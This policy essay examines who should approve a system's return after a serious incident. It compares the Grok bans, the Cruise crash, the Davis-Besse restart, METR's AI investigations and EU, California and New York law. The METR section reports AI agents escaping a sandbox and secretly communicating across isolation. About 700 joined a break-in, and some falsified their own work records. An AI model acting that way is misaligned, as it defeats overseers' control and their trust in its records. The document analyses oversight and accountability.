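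Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, notify it of significant jailbreaks, and let it test the repairs. These commitments are useful, but Anthropic had strong reasons to make them regardless of the risk. Bove points out that the company had just filed for a stock market listing, and that the possibility of the government switching off its models at any time could jeopardize the listing.

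### Grok's return on a promise

In January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers through the social network X. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) attributes the block to sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fake images of real people. Malaysia also blocked Grok, and Business Today (2026) reports that the Philippines did too.

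Indonesia let Grok return after about three weeks, on what the communications ministry called "a conditional basis and under strict supervision" (Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). X had committed in writing to comply with Indonesian law. It told the ministry it had strengthened its technical safeguards, limited certain features, tightened its internal policies and set up procedures for responding to incidents (MLex, *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge*, 2026).

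The ministry planned to verify these measures continuously once Grok was back and to ban it again if it found violations, Marketing-Interactive reported. Malaysia had lifted its own restrictions the week before, after confirming that X had put extra measures in place. Malaysian regulators also met representatives of X, according to Republic World (2026). Malaysia was somewhat stricter because it checked before restoring access, but confirming that measures are in place does not establish that they work.

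Either government could have tested Grok fairly easily by asking it for prohibited images in thousands of different ways and counting how often it produced them. The argument for a conditional return is that the ministry could quickly reimpose the ban, and that X had a reason to comply as long as that threat remained. However, the ministry can act only on violations it finds. Someone can make an image in private and share it with a few people, and the person it shows may never learn that it exists.

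### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and showed it a video. The DMV later said that the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what steps the company would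 have to take to apply for reinstatement.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm found that Cruise's staff had meant to show regulators the full video, but poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it and relied on the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them.

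Cruise fixed the software fault within weeks, recalling 950 cars in November and changing their software so they would stay still after a similar crash. It had much more trouble repairing its relationship with the authorities. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had brought driverless rides back to California.

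A car regulator gets most of its evidence from the manufacturer, so if the manufacturer leaves out the worst part of one incident, the regulator has to doubt the rest of the evidence too. The same applies to AI incidents, because the developer has the model and the logs, and usually employs the only people who understand them. Candour doesn't show that a repair works, though, since a company can be honest about a product that is still dangerous.

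An authority that demands candour should distinguish hiding a known fact from correcting an honest mistake. When Anthropic revised its July 2026 explanation of its models' break-ins, it said it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. Punishing such corrections would encourage developers to publish later or defend their first account. A better rule would require developers to report the facts quickly, label early explanations as provisional and correct them when the evidence changes.

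### The Davis-Besse checklist

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio probably had the most thorough return to service of these cases. In March 2002 workers found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a football-sized cavity through more than six inches of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had missed a chance to find the damage earlier. Its staff had been worried about cracks at similar plants and had drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that it had made that decision largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy.

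For the restart, by contrast, the NRC set up a special oversight panel, which met in public near the plant. In August 2002 it published a checklist that FirstEnergy had to complete before the reactor could run again. The checklist covered the damaged lid and the plant's other safety equipment. It also required FirstEnergy to explain why its staff and managers had let the damage go on for years, to correct its inspection and maintenance programmes, and to show that the organisation was ready to run the plant safely.

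Replacing the lid was not enough, because the corrosion was not the root cause. Workers had seen acid deposits on the lid before and had not cleaned them off completely or found out where they came from. An organisation that ignored those signs could ignore others, and the wider review found more problems. For example, debris could have blocked the system that recirculates cooling water after an accident, or damaged some of the emergency pumps.

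The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery. It required annual independent assessments of the plant for five years, covering operations, engineering, safety culture and how well the plant corrected problems. The panel continued its extra oversight into 2005. By then the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $600 million.

In 2010 the plant found new cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the replacement lid, much sooner than expected. Cracks of this kind had caused the original leak, so part of the technical fault had come back. This time the operator found them in a planned inspection, before they could cause comparable damage. One case is not proof that the checklist made the difference, but a good return procedure should aim for this outcome when nobody can rule out a recurrence.

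The checklist was weakest on management. Congress's audit office criticised the NRC in 2004 for having no established way to assess a plant's safety culture. Inspectors can't measure safety culture directly, as they can the thickness of a steel lid, so they have to judge it from interviews, surveys and how the organisation handles problems.

AI developers have similar organisational failures to correct. OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in May 2026 and let the evaluation continue, and Anthropic's staff dismissed some correct warnings as false positives. A checklist for an AI system could require the developer to show that it has changed how it handles such warnings. The reviewer could test this more objectively than with a survey by raising realistic false alarms without notice and recording what staff do and how long they take to respond.

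### What outside investigators could see

An outside evaluator could in principle do the checking without the delay of a government process. The non-profit METR took part in the two largest attempts so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its work with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but twice invited them back to clear up questions and give them more complete data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

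This was much more than an outsider could have learned from OpenAI's public statements. The agents had researched how to alter the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. A developer that tests a repair by replaying an incident from such a record may be replaying events that did not happen.

The investigation had several limits:

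- OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.
- There was too much material to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' written reasoning, and the investigators paraphrased others.
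- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The investigators say this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The exclusion of repairs matters most for a decision to return a system, because METR could explain what the agents had done without judging whether OpenAI's changes would stop them doing it again. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked the key findings of OpenAI's own investigation and helped to identify improvements. METR has since proposed wider investigations that would cover repairs. The Decoder, a technology news site,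 reports that investigators would look for the root cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned repairs would reliably address it. They would need to run the models themselves, see complete records and interview staff. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own incidents is closer to that proposal. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may tell it confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. However, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company had lifted its pause on security evaluations before it finished investigating, while it was still planning METR's review. OpenAI had also restarted some of its work before METR published.

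Anthropic has since given METR more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's and would publish its results.

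More access has not always meant more public evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts, so readers knew that they were relying on METR's judgement.

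That judgement has not always matched the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement suggests that METR was not just trying to please the company.

Critics doubt that this is enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for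 trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned about the dangers of AI.

Commercial evaluators have fewer of these ties but need someone to pay them. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, although no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. An evaluator with that much at stake has an incentive to please its client, as does a psychologist who relies on one police department for work.

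### Comparing the three deciders

| | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most, though incomplete | Hours to days | Least | To owners and customers, and to courts if someone sues |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer shares | Weeks to months | Partial | Mainly its reputation |
| Public authority | Depends on reports and its own testers | From under three weeks (Fable 5) to two years (Davis-Besse) | From the developer, but not from politics | To legislatures, courts and voters |

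A developer is well suited to deciding whether to withdraw an AI system but badly suited to having the only say over its return. The best argument for leaving that decision to the developer is that nobody else understands the system as well or can act as fast. Anthropic stopped its security evaluations on the day it began looking for incidents. A developer can also rerun a failure thousands of times, and it will take much of the blame if the model fails again. But its knowledge has gaps, and Anthropic discovered one incident seven months after it happened. The developer also earns money as soon as the system returns, while outsiders may bear much of the harm if the failure recurs.

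An outside evaluator has technical skill and less to gain from the decision, and it can publish a disagreement that an employee might have to keep quiet about. It is also the only one of the three that could compare repairs at several companies in detail. But a developer can end the arrangement, narrow its scope or restart the system before the evaluator has finished. An evaluator that wrongly clears a system may lose its reputation, but it is not legally accountable to the people harmed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about whether the science of evaluation is good enough yet. If it isn't, giving evaluators a veto would not solve the problem.

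Only a public authority can force a developer to hand over records and keep a system offline. It can also give full weight to the interests of people who never chose to use the system, and courts can review its decisions. But it may know too little or respond to the wrong pressures. The NRC let Davis-Besse keep running partly to save its owner money, and the US government withdrew Fable 5 over a finding that seems to have been minor. An authority also has to address the right question. Police arbitrators can reinstate officers, but they mostly decide whether the punishment was fair, not whether the officer is safe.

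For a serious incident, the developer could make the case for return, an evaluator it did not choose could look for flaws in that case, and a public authority could decide. This would be too slow for small faults, so the developer could still decide alone when the harm from a recurrence would be minor and easy to reverse. Someone else would have to define which incidents qualify, or a developer could avoid review by rating its own incidents as minor.

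### What the law covers

Most AI law deals with reporting an incident, and some of it with taking a model out of use. Very little covers the return.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

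The Act has no separate procedure for approving a return. The closest provision lets a developer offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding. The Commission could use this to set conditions for a model's return, but the Act does not specify what tests the model would have to pass.

The Act also lets national authorities order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule is sensible for any AI incident, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

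California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers part of what went wrong at Cruise. It gives no official the power to order a model's withdrawal or refuse its return. However, developers that deploy a substantially modified version of a model must publish a new report on it, which would include many repaired models.

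OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a developer can meet the Californian and European rules without setting criteria for return. After an incident, the company investigates the root cause, scope and impact, and then works on longer-term solutions, but the section on incidents does not specify what must be true before the model goes back into use. Elsewhere, the framework requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. A regulator could ask for that document before the model returns and check whether the incident had brought about one of those conditions.

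New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's original bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped a dangerous model from returning to deployment, but the final version dropped that ban.

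| Law | Incident reports | Power to order withdrawal | Power over return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Required | Yes | Indirect, through binding commitments |
| California's frontier law | Required | No | No, but a substantially modified model needs a new public report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Required | No | No |
| US export controls | Not their purpose | Yes, in effect | Yes, by lifting the controls |

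Export controls gave the US government the most direct power over a model's return, although they are not a safety law and set no test for whether a model is safe. AP reports that a June 2026 executive order separately created a framework for officials to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the framework was still unfinished at the start of July, but OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. Because the vetting takes place before a model's public release, it may not apply to a withdrawn model that returns. If it doesn't, a developer could redeploy a repaired model without government vetting, even though a model with a known failure probably needs vetting more than a new one does.
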